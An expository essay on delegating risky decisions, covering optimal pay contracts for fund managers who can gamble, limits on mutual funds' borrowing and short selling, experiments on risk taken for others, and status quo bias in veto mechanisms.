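Investors can forbid a fund manager to borrow or sell short (sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price), and they can also change how the manager's pay depends on returns. Managers usually have limited liability, meaning their pay cannot fall below some minimum however much the fund loses. If a manager gets a fifth of any gain and bears none of any loss, the manager's pay is convex in returns. An even chance of gaining or losing 10 then earns the manager 1 on average, although the fund's average gain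 is zero. A bonus for reaching a target has a similar effect on a manager who is below the target.

Agarwal, Gómez and Priestley (2012) explain in *Management Compensation and Market Timing under Portfolio Constraints* that American rules require the incentive fees of mutual funds to be symmetric around a benchmark. Few funds charge such fees. In one sample they cite of over 5,000 funds, only 365 charged a fee that depended on anything beyond a percentage of assets. Even a fee that is a plain percentage of assets can give the management company a convex payoff, because good performance attracts more new money than poor performance drives away.

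### When the manager can add risk at will

Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020), in *Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent*, work out the best pay scheme for an agent who can freely take on risk. The agent first chooses how hard to work, and more effort makes high results more likely. The agent then sees the result x that the work would produce and may replace it with any lottery whose average is x. The principal observes only the final result and bases pay on it.

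Suppose a fund's profit can be anything from 0 to 100. The manager is risk-neutral, cannot be made to pay for poor results, and dislikes effort as much as losing 1.2.

| Profit in prospect | Chance with effort | Chance without effort | Best chance of reaching 80 by gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.625 |
| 80 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

If the manager could not gamble, a bonus of 6 for a profit of at least 80 would be just enough to make effort worthwhile. Effort raises the chance of the bonus from 0.2 to 0.4, which is worth 1.2 to the manager, and the investor pays 2.4 on average. But a manager heading for a profit of 50 can switch to a lottery that yields 80 with probability five eighths and 0 otherwise. This raises the chance of the bonus to 0.7 with effort and 0.55 without. Effort is then worth only 0.9, so the manager stops working. To restore the incentive,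 the investor has to raise the bonus to 8 and pay 5.6 on average.

Paying the manager a tenth of the profit gives the same incentive at the same average cost, and the manager no longer gains by gambling. The following pay schedules all make effort just worthwhile.

| Pay | Average pay | Investor's average profit after pay | Certainty equivalent for a square-root investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 if profit reaches 80 | 5.6 | 50.4 | 35.3 |
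| A tenth of profit | 5.6 | 50.4 | 48.0 |
| A fifth of profit, up to a profit of 50 | 8.8 | 47.2 | 44.6 |

Barron and colleagues' first result generalises the comparison between the first two rows. By gambling, the agent can turn any pay schedule into its upper concave envelope, the tight string in the drawing of the veto mechanism. The principal can offer that envelope directly, which preserves the agent's incentive to work and removes the reason to gamble. The best contract therefore makes the agent's utility concave in output. If either party is strictly risk-averse, the principal does strictly better with such a contract than by letting the agent gamble.

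For a risk-neutral agent with limited liability, the best concave schedule is a straight line. A schedule that flattens out, like the one in the third row, can be replaced with a line that starts from the same minimum and is worth as much to the agent. The line pays less after low results and more after high ones. Because effort makes high results more likely, the agent works at least as hard. The principal also bears less risk, since the higher payments come when profits are high. The line is the only optimal schedule if the principal is even slightly risk-averse, and it is still optimal if the principal is risk-neutral. For a risk-neutral principal, the only reason to discourage gambling is that it makes effort more expensive to reward.

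If adding noise costs the agent something, the best schedule is slightly convex, but not convex enough to make gambling worthwhile.

### How limits and pay work together

In the example, a rule that reliably stopped the manager from gambling would let the investor go back to the bonus of 6 and save 3.2 on average. Barron and colleagues assume that no such rule is available, because the principal cannot list all the times and ways the agent might take risks. Even a fund contract that forbids borrowing can hardly stop the manager from choosing a more volatile share.

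An incomplete ban can still be valuable. Suppose that borrowing would allow the fund to lose as much as 100. Because pay cannot be negative, the manager's tenth must then be measured from −100 upwards, which raises average pay to 15.6. That leaves the investor with 40.4, less than the 44 from paying nothing and accepting an idle manager. A ban on borrowing that rules out losses makes incentive pay worthwhile and raises the investor's expected profit to 50.4, even if the investor has no aversion to risk. More generally in the model, as the worst possible result gets worse without limit, the effort that the principal finds worth paying for shrinks to zero.

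Limits also have a drawback that pay does not. In the model that Agarwal and colleagues study, a manager who may neither borrow nor sell short has less reason to gather information, because the limits may prevent the manager from acting on it. The investor can restore some of the incentive by rewarding performance relative to a well-chosen benchmark. This reward is larger when the investor is more risk-tolerant relative to the manager.

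### Convex pay and cautious managers

It is tempting to conclude that removing stock options from a manager's pay will always make the manager more careful. Stephen Ross showed in *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004) that this is wrong. If the manager's utility from money is U and the fund's value x brings pay s(x), the manager judges the fund's risks by the utility U(s(x)). Where these functions are smooth, the coefficient of absolute risk aversion for fund risks is

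r(s(x))·s′(x) − s″(x)/s′(x),

where r is the manager's own coefficient. The last term is the effect people usually have in mind: convex pay has a positive s″, which reduces risk aversion. But pay also moves the manager to a different level of wealth, s(x), where the manager may be more risk-averse, and it magnifies or shrinks the fund's risks by the factor s′(x).

Suppose the manager has square-root utility and the fund is worth 100. A manager who received the fund's whole value would give up 1.01 to avoid an even chance of gaining or losing 20. Now suppose the manager receives only the excess over 64, as an option holder would. The same gamble turns pay of 36 into 16 or 56, and the manager would give up 3.03 of fund value to avoid it, so the option makes the manager more cautious. When the fund is worth 70, the option has the opposite effect, and the manager accepts the gamble because pay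 of 6 can rise to 26 but cannot fall below zero.

Ross concluded that no incentive schedule makes every expected-utility maximiser less risk-averse, since some people are much more averse to risk when paid s(x) than when paid x. A guaranteed minimum that leaves all higher pay unchanged comes closest and, like the outside options discussed earlier, never makes anyone more cautious.

The condition in Barron and colleagues' theorem applies to the manager's utility, not to pay. If a manager has square-root utility and pay proportional to the square of profit, the pay schedule is convex but utility is linear in profit, so the manager has no reason to gamble. An investor who uses pay to discourage risk-taking therefore has to know something about the manager's tastes and wealth, while an investor who bans an instrument does not.

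### Choosing a bonus threshold

Bonuses are common, and they can be optimal if the manager has fewer ways to change the risk. Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, consider a risk-neutral investor and a risk-neutral manager with limited liability. The manager chooses whether to make an effort and how risky a portfolio to hold. The average return is highest at an intermediate level of risk. Pay must not fall as returns rise, because the manager could then earn more by destroying some of the return.

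In the simplest version of the model, a manager who makes no effort can hold only a safe asset. In one example, a manager who does make an effort can choose among three portfolios. The low-risk portfolio returns between 4 and 6, the medium-risk one between 3.2 and 7.2, and the high-risk one between 0 and 10. Within each range, all returns are equally likely. The medium-risk portfolio has the highest average return, 5.2, compared with 5 for the other two. A manager who gets a fixed bonus for reaching a threshold return picks the portfolio most likely to reach it.

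| Threshold | Cautious portfolio | Middle portfolio | Bold portfolio | Manager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 75% | 67.5% | 55% | cautious |
| 5 | 50% | 55% | 50% | middle |
| 6 | 0% | 30% | 40% | bold |

Any threshold between 4.8 and about 5.33 leads the manager to choose the middle portfolio. (Palomino and Prat give a wider range, from 4.5 to 5.833, but that range does not follow from their distributions.) The investor can set the bonus just high enough to compensate for the effort, so the manager takes the right risk and earns nothing extra.

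More realistically, a manager who makes no effort can still buy risky assets at random and might earn the bonus by luck. The investor then has to pay the manager more than the cost of effort. Palomino and Prat show that a bonus is still among the best contracts if a standard method of solving such problems is valid, but the manager generally takes the wrong level of risk. A higher threshold for the bonus makes it harder to earn by luck, but also encourages riskier portfolios, in which effort is harder to tell from luck.

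Which effect prevails depends on how quickly the average return falls as the manager moves away from the best level of risk. If it falls quickly, the investor sets a high threshold and the manager takes too much risk. If it falls slowly, the investor sets a low threshold and the manager is too cautious. Palomino and Prat derive this for the case in which effort makes only a small difference and is a very slight burden on the manager.

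Limiting a manager's options can therefore increase the risk the manager takes. A manager who may buy only domestic shares has fewer ways to adjust risk without sacrificing returns. According to Palomino and Prat, such a manager should face a higher threshold than one who may buy any share, and will take more risk as a result. Their pay scheme also relies on a restriction on short selling, which they assume from the start. Without it, the manager might want unlimited risk, and there might be no best contract.

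In Palomino and Prat's model, the manager chooses only once, from a fixed range of portfolios, which is why the bonus is optimal there and not in Barron and colleagues' model. A manager who could change the portfolio late in the year, after seeing that the fund was heading for 4, would gamble to reach 5. Palomino and Prat suspect that bonuses would do worse in that case. They also note that the optimal contract would be smoother if either party were risk-averse.

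### What fund contracts forbid

The Investment Company Act of 1940 requires American mutual funds to state their policies on borrowing, lending, commodities and several other activities. Only a shareholder vote can change these policies, as K&L Gates' *Managing a Fund's Portfolio* explains. A fund can therefore commit to such limits in the way that models of delegation assume.

*Why constrain your mutual fund manager?* (Almazan, Brown and colleagues, 2004) is the main study of the limits. It covers American funds that invested in domestic shares between 1994 and 2000. Agarwal and colleagues cite some of its figures. About 70 per cent of funds barred short selling, and more than 90 per cent barred buying shares with money borrowed from a broker. Fewer than 1 per cent of the funds that could buy options did so, and fewer than 15 per cent of those that could buy futures did.

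Bans on short selling have since become less common, but the practice is still rare. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Don’t Most Mutual Funds Short Sell?*, found that about half of actively managed equity funds prohibited it. Slightly over 40 per cent allowed it but had held no short positions in the previous two years, and about 8 per cent had held some.

Almazan and colleagues found that restrictions were more common in funds that had more company insiders on the board, had more experienced managers, were run by a team instead of a single manager, or did not belong to a large fund family. Most of this pattern may arise because funds use limits on holdings to replace monitoring and career worries that would otherwise restrain the manager. Insiders are less likely to challenge the management company, and an experienced manager has less to fear from one bad year than a newcomer who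 is still building a reputation.

Funds with many restrictions earned similar risk-adjusted returns to funds with few. Almazan and colleagues see this as a sign that each fund had chosen the limits that suited it. But we would equally expect similar returns if most of the limits made no difference.

### What the limits do to risk and returns

Later studies give some support to this second reading. Fulkerson and Hong (2021), in *Investment restrictions and fund performance*, followed funds whose contracts changed between 1996 and 2011, when restrictions became fewer. Removing restrictions did not improve performance, attract more money or change risk on average, but it made a change of manager more likely. Fulkerson and Hong conclude that the restrictions were not binding.

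Calluzzo, Moneta and Topaloglu (2017), in *Use of Leverage, Short Sales, and Options by Mutual Funds*, examined 104,849 regulatory filings from 1999 to 2015, in which funds reported whether they were allowed to use each instrument and whether they had used it. Funds with permission had more volatile returns and more exposure to the market than funds without it. Among funds with permission, those that used the instruments also held riskier shares than those that did not. Calluzzo and colleagues suspect moral hazard, in which managers worry less about the risk of the shares they buy because they know they can protect the portfolio with options or short sales.

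Such a comparison cannot show that permission caused the extra risk, because funds that planned to take more risk may have asked for more freedom. Fulkerson and Hong's study provides better evidence on causation because it compares the same funds before and after a change. But an average effect of zero could also hide opposite effects. Calluzzo and colleagues found that borrowing was associated with higher risk, while short sales and options were associated with lower volatility and less exposure to the market. *Mutual Funds that Borrow* reports a similar split between borrowing and derivatives. A contract that bans all of these instruments may therefore remove some of the manager's ways to reduce risk.

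Despite their lower volatility, funds that used short sales or options had more risk specific to their own holdings and more frequent extreme losses. Across all the instruments, users earned 0.46 percentage points a year less than funds that had permission but did not use it, after adjusting for common sources of return. The shortfall came mainly from borrowing and buying options.

The few funds that sell short on a large scale did better in An and colleagues' study, with their shares and short positions earning nearly 5 per cent a year more than their risks would explain. But these funds kept 37 per cent of their assets in cash, partly because their investors were quick to withdraw money, so their value moved only about 0.63 per cent for each 1 per cent move in the market. Their total returns were no higher than those of ordinary funds. In this study, the freedom to sell short went with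 less market risk. An and colleagues attribute the rarity of such funds to investors' behaviour, not to bans.

### Caution or weak supervision

None of these studies shows that investors limit managers because the managers are less risk-averse. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier suggestions that managers' risk aversion might explain which funds adopt restrictions, but the only evidence is fund characteristics that might reflect risk aversion. Weak supervision would explain the characteristics in Almazan and colleagues' study at least as well. Separating the two explanations would require measuring investors' and managers' attitudes to risk and comparing funds with similar supervision.

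Calluzzo and colleagues' findings also suggest that supervision matters. Institutional shareholders tend to monitor managers more closely than individuals do. Complex instruments were associated with poor results for investors in funds with few institutional shareholders, but not in funds with many. A difference in risk preferences alone would not obviously produce this pattern.

Another reason to doubt that caution is the main motive is that an investor who finds a fund too risky can put less money into it and keep the rest in cash. This works if the investor knows how risky the fund is, so a limit on holdings may be useful mainly because it makes the risk predictable. The limit would then appeal to bold investors as well as cautious ones.

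The nearest thing to evidence on investors' attitudes to risk concerns managers' pay. Incentive fees are more common in funds that invest mainly in shares. Agarwal and colleagues argue that these funds attract less risk-averse investors, and in their model, incentives should be stronger when investors are less risk-averse. But they infer investors' attitudes from the type of fund, and share funds differ from bond funds in many other ways.

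## Experiments on risk taken for others and on leaving things as they are

Laboratory experiments can measure attitudes to risk directly, unlike the studies of mutual funds. In a typical experiment, people choose between a safe sum and a gamble, once for themselves and once for somebody else, and the second choice doesn't affect their own pay. If people take more risk for others than for themselves, a principal should expect a bolder agent even when the agent has no bonus to earn and no fallback.

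In *Are You Risk Averse over Other People's Money?*, Chakravarty, Harrison and colleagues (2011) found that participants took more risk for an anonymous stranger than for themselves. This held in choices between lotteries and in sealed-bid auctions, where a low bid is risky because it wins less often but earns more if it wins. Participants also took more risk than they thought the stranger would want. The second finding matters more for delegation, since a principal cares whether the agent follows the principal's tastes.

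Most later experiments compare only choices for oneself with choices for another. They are still relevant to the models because choosers and recipients usually come from the same pool, so the two groups should be equally cautious, on average, when choosing for themselves. Principals do not pick real agents at random, however, and people who become fund managers may already be bolder than their clients.

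### The average difference is small

Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019), in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, pooled 49 studies with 7,576 participants. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations, where a positive number means people took more risk for others than for themselves.

| Decisions | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
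| All | 0.01 | −0.09 to 0.11 |
| Financial | 0.04 | −0.10 to 0.17 |
| Financial, gains only | 0.16 | −0.00 to 0.33 |
| Financial, gains with a possible loss | −0.02 | −0.20 to 0.16 |
| Financial, losses only | −0.26 | −0.51 to −0.02 |
| Medical | −0.30 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Interpersonal, such as whether to ask someone out | 0.57 | 0.30 to 0.85 |

Batteux and colleagues had expected the difference between gains and losses. People tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and to seek it when they stand to lose. If they feel less emotion about someone else's money, they should be closer to risk neutral when choosing for others, taking more risk over gains and less over losses. The financial estimates go in these directions, though the one for gains narrowly misses statistical significance. If the explanation is right, agents are bolder than their principals over gains and more cautious over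 losses. Nearly all the financial studies used small sums, so they are a poor guide to decisions about pension funds.

Other reviews differ somewhat. *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing* (Mayiwar, 2025) reports that Polman and Wu's 2020 meta-analysis found that people take slightly more risk for others, by 0.10 standard deviations. People took more risk for strangers and less for vulnerable recipients such as patients. Marginal Revolution's *We are more risk-averse for other people* (2021) quotes another meta-analysis, which found more caution for others when losses were possible, by 0.33 standard deviations, and no difference when only gains were possible.

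Mayiwar's own four experiments are unusual because they tested people who make decisions for others at work. The 1,337 participants in Norway included financial advisers at a trade union and leaders at a municipality and a hospital. Each considered a hypothetical choice between a safe and a risky plan, either for themselves or for a client or colleague. On a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the safe plan) to 9 (strongly prefer the risky one), the financial advisers averaged 3.45 for their own pension and 3.19 for a client's, a difference that was not significant. The other three experiments found even smaller differences.

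When Mayiwar looked at which plan people picked, instead of how strongly they preferred it, the advisers were significantly more cautious for clients, while the other groups again showed no difference. The experiment with advisers could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.36 standard deviations or more, so it cannot rule out a gap as small as Polman and Wu's.

A newer experiment suggests the opposite. In *Neural correlates of risky monetary decision-making impacting others*, Fede, Jefferson and Romines (2026) offered 38 people in a brain scanner a choice between a certain gain of 25 cents and a gamble that could win or lose 1 or 5 dollars. Participants gambled 55 per cent of the time when the possible loss fell on someone else and 46 per cent when it fell on themselves. This is weak evidence, because there were few participants and the p-value was 0.0499. The other people never received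 any money, although most participants believed they would.

### Incentives and accountability

Pay has a clearer effect on the risks people take for others. Andersson, Holm and colleagues ran an experiment on a large random sample in *Risking Other People's Money*. They gave some decision makers hedged pay contracts or put them in tournaments, so that the decision makers gained from exposing others to more risk. The decision makers responded strongly to both incentives, though altruistic people responded less. Incentives can make an agent bolder than the principal even if both have the same taste for risk, much as the private fallback did in the example of the risky project.

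Accountability discourages people from taking more risk for others than for themselves. Batteux and colleagues cite an investment experiment by Pollmann, Potters and Trautmann in which people took more risk for others, but the difference disappeared once the experimenters held them accountable. They also cite evidence that doctors choose more conservatively for patients than for themselves for fear of legal action. Too few experiments varied accountability for their meta-analysis to estimate its effect.

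Concern about blame may also explain why some studies find that people are more cautious over gains when choosing for others, contrary to the idea that they choose more neutrally. *Self-Other Differences in Decision-Making under Risk* suggests that people choosing for others prefer sure gains, for which they can take credit, and avoid sure losses, for which they would be blamed. Sharing the outcome has a less consistent effect. In the first study in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, participants chose lotteries less often when a partner was also affected, but in the second study they did not.

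A principal who can hold an agent to account may therefore have less need to restrict the agent's options. This fits the suggestion that mutual funds use limits on holdings as a substitute for supervision.

### When choosing for someone else costs money

Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) argue in *I Choose For You* that the usual experiment gives people too little reason to choose carefully, because a selfish person has no stake in what a stranger gets. They tested another method on 267 American adults. The median participant found a sure $9 as good as an even chance of $18.50. Such a participant then considered two gifts to a stranger, a sure $13.50 and an even chance of $27.75, each one and a half times the original amount. For each gift, they stated how large a payment to themselves was worth as much to them. Someone who values the sure gift more than the risky one counts as more risk-averse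 for the stranger than for themselves.

The same people also made the usual cost-free choices for a stranger. For lotteries with an even chance of winning, the two methods gave opposite results.

| | Choices that cost the chooser money | Cost-free choices |
|---|---|---|
| More risk-averse for themselves | 24% | 60% |
| Equally risk-averse | 31% | 13% |
| More risk-averse for the stranger | 45% | 27% |

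The first column leaves out selfish participants, the fifth of the sample who almost never gave up anything for a stranger. Leaving them out of the second column as well hardly changes it.

Agranov and colleagues prefer the costly method, partly because it better predicted answers to a question they had held back. But that question, like the costly method, asked people to choose between money for themselves and a gamble for a stranger, which gave the costly method an advantage. Agranov and colleagues also cite Christine Exley's finding that people use risk as an excuse to give less to charity. Someone who did this would put a low value on the risky gift, and so would appear more cautious for others under the costly method. An agent choosing between a safe and a risky investment for a client is not deciding whether to give the client money. The cost-free choices therefore seem closer to delegation,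 even if people make them less carefully.

Neither method suggests a large gap between risk aversion for oneself and for a stranger. Agranov and colleagues also fitted utilities of the form x to the power k, where a lower k means more risk aversion. The cost-free choices gave a k of 0.63 for oneself and 0.67 for a stranger, which is not a significant difference. The costly choices gave 0.62 for oneself and 0.55 for a stranger.

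In the example of the risky project, a principal with k = 0.63 would want the project if its chance of success was above 0.525, and an agent using k = 0.67 would start it above 0.504. The projects that only the agent wanted would lower the principal's expected utility by about 0.0002, while those they both wanted would raise it by about 0.11. With the estimates from costly choices, the agent would be more cautious than the principal and turn down some projects the principal wanted. A ban would block the rest of them too. In the original example, only a much larger gap, between a risk-neutral agent and a cube-root principal, justified the ban.

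These are averages, and individuals differ from one another and across tasks. Eriksen, Kvaløy and Luzuriaga (2017) measured each participant's choices in three ways. They found a weak tendency to take less risk with others' money, but most participants switched between taking more, less and the same amount of risk. Participants nevertheless believed that other people take more risk with others' money than with their own, and that others were more risk-averse than themselves. A principal who shares the first belief may restrict agents who are no bolder than the principal.

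### Blame and inaction

The theorem on veto mechanisms also treats the status quo differently from new options. As support, Hu and Lei cite Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012). In its experiment, one player could give each of the four players 5 points, or choose an unfair split that gave 9 each to themselves and a second player and 1 each to two receivers. The first player could also let the second player choose. A receiver could then pay to punish the others. When the second player was given the choice and chose the unfair split, receivers directed most of the punishment at that player. Avoiding punishment was a strong motive for the first player to delegate.

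The experiment shows that people blame whoever makes the final choice. It does not show that they blame change more than inaction, because neither allocation was a status quo. It also suggests a reason to delegate more, since a principal who fears blame can gain by leaving the decision to the agent. A principal who vetoes the agent's proposals remains responsible for the outcome.

Evidence on inaction itself is more relevant. In 1982 Kahneman and Tversky described two investors who could each have been 1,200 dollars better off. One had considered switching to a better share but kept the old one, while the other had owned the better share and sold it. Ninety-two per cent of respondents said the investor who sold would feel more regret. Both had the same financial result, so the difference must come from how people judge action and inaction.

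Keeping the status quo usually means doing nothing, so a preference for one is hard to distinguish from a preference for the other. Ritov and Baron separated them in *Status-Quo and Omission Biases* (1992) by describing situations in which things would change unless someone acted. Respondents still tended to favour inaction, even though it now led to change. This weakens the case for a special attitude to the status quo in delegation. If a principal must act to veto a proposal and keep things as they are, a dislike of acting would favour letting it through.

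### What the theorem needs

A veto is useful only if the ordering by risk aversion fails once the comparison includes the status quo. An outside option of constant value is enough to make it fail, even without any psychological bias.

In the continuous model, the status quo is worth 0 to the agent and −0.25 to the principal. A new policy of strength 0 is also worth 0 to the agent, but −θ² to the principal. If the principal's utility were a concave transformation of the agent's over all options, the principal would have to value these two options equally, since the agent does. They are equal only when θ is 0.5. The principal prefers the status quo in higher states and the new policy in lower ones.

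Besides the customer who declines a purchase, Hu and Lei give the example of an investor who turns down an entrepreneur and earns the market interest rate, however good the project would have been. Assuming that the status quo has a constant value is less realistic for a government whose current policy does more harm in some states of the world than in others.

Suppose keeping the status quo has the same consequences as a new policy of strength 0, so it is worth −θ² to the principal. The ordering then holds over all options. Now suppose the principal also has a simple status quo bias and loses a fixed amount of utility c, perhaps from blame, whenever adopting a new policy. Relative to the new options, the status quo is then worth c − θ². The ordering now fails in every state, because the principal prefers the status quo to a policy of strength 0 while the agent is indifferent between them.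 The principal still cannot use the agent's knowledge, however.

To see why, expand the principal's payoff from a new policy:

−(a − θ)² = −a² + 2θa − θ².

The state affects the choice between lotteries only through the term 2θa. The average of a, counting the status quo as 0, is the agent's expected utility, which must be the same after every report, so the same lottery is best in every state. If all states are equally likely, the principal adopts the policy ½ when c is below ¼ and keeps the status quo when c is above ¼, without asking the agent.

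A bias that grows with the harm can make the agent's knowledge useful. Suppose the principal counts only half of the harm from keeping the status quo, which is then worth −θ²/2. The method used for the continuous model then gives a rule that adopts the policy 0.455 in states up to about 0.644. In higher states, the policy is about 0.707θ, and the principal vetoes it with a probability that rises to 0.36 at θ = 1. The principal's expected payoff is about −0.078, compared with −0.083 from the fixed policy ½.

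Hu and Lei's psychological explanation is of this second kind. They suggest that policy makers may be insensitive to the outcome of keeping the status quo because they feel less responsible for it. The experiments on regret and omission support the weaker claim that people judge a bad result more harshly when it follows from action. Kahneman and Tversky's example uses a single loss of 1,200 dollars, so it cannot show whether the extra regret is a fixed amount or grows with the loss. To find out, an experimenter would have to vary the harm from doing nothing independently of the harm from acting, and measure how people's choices between sure options and lotteries change.
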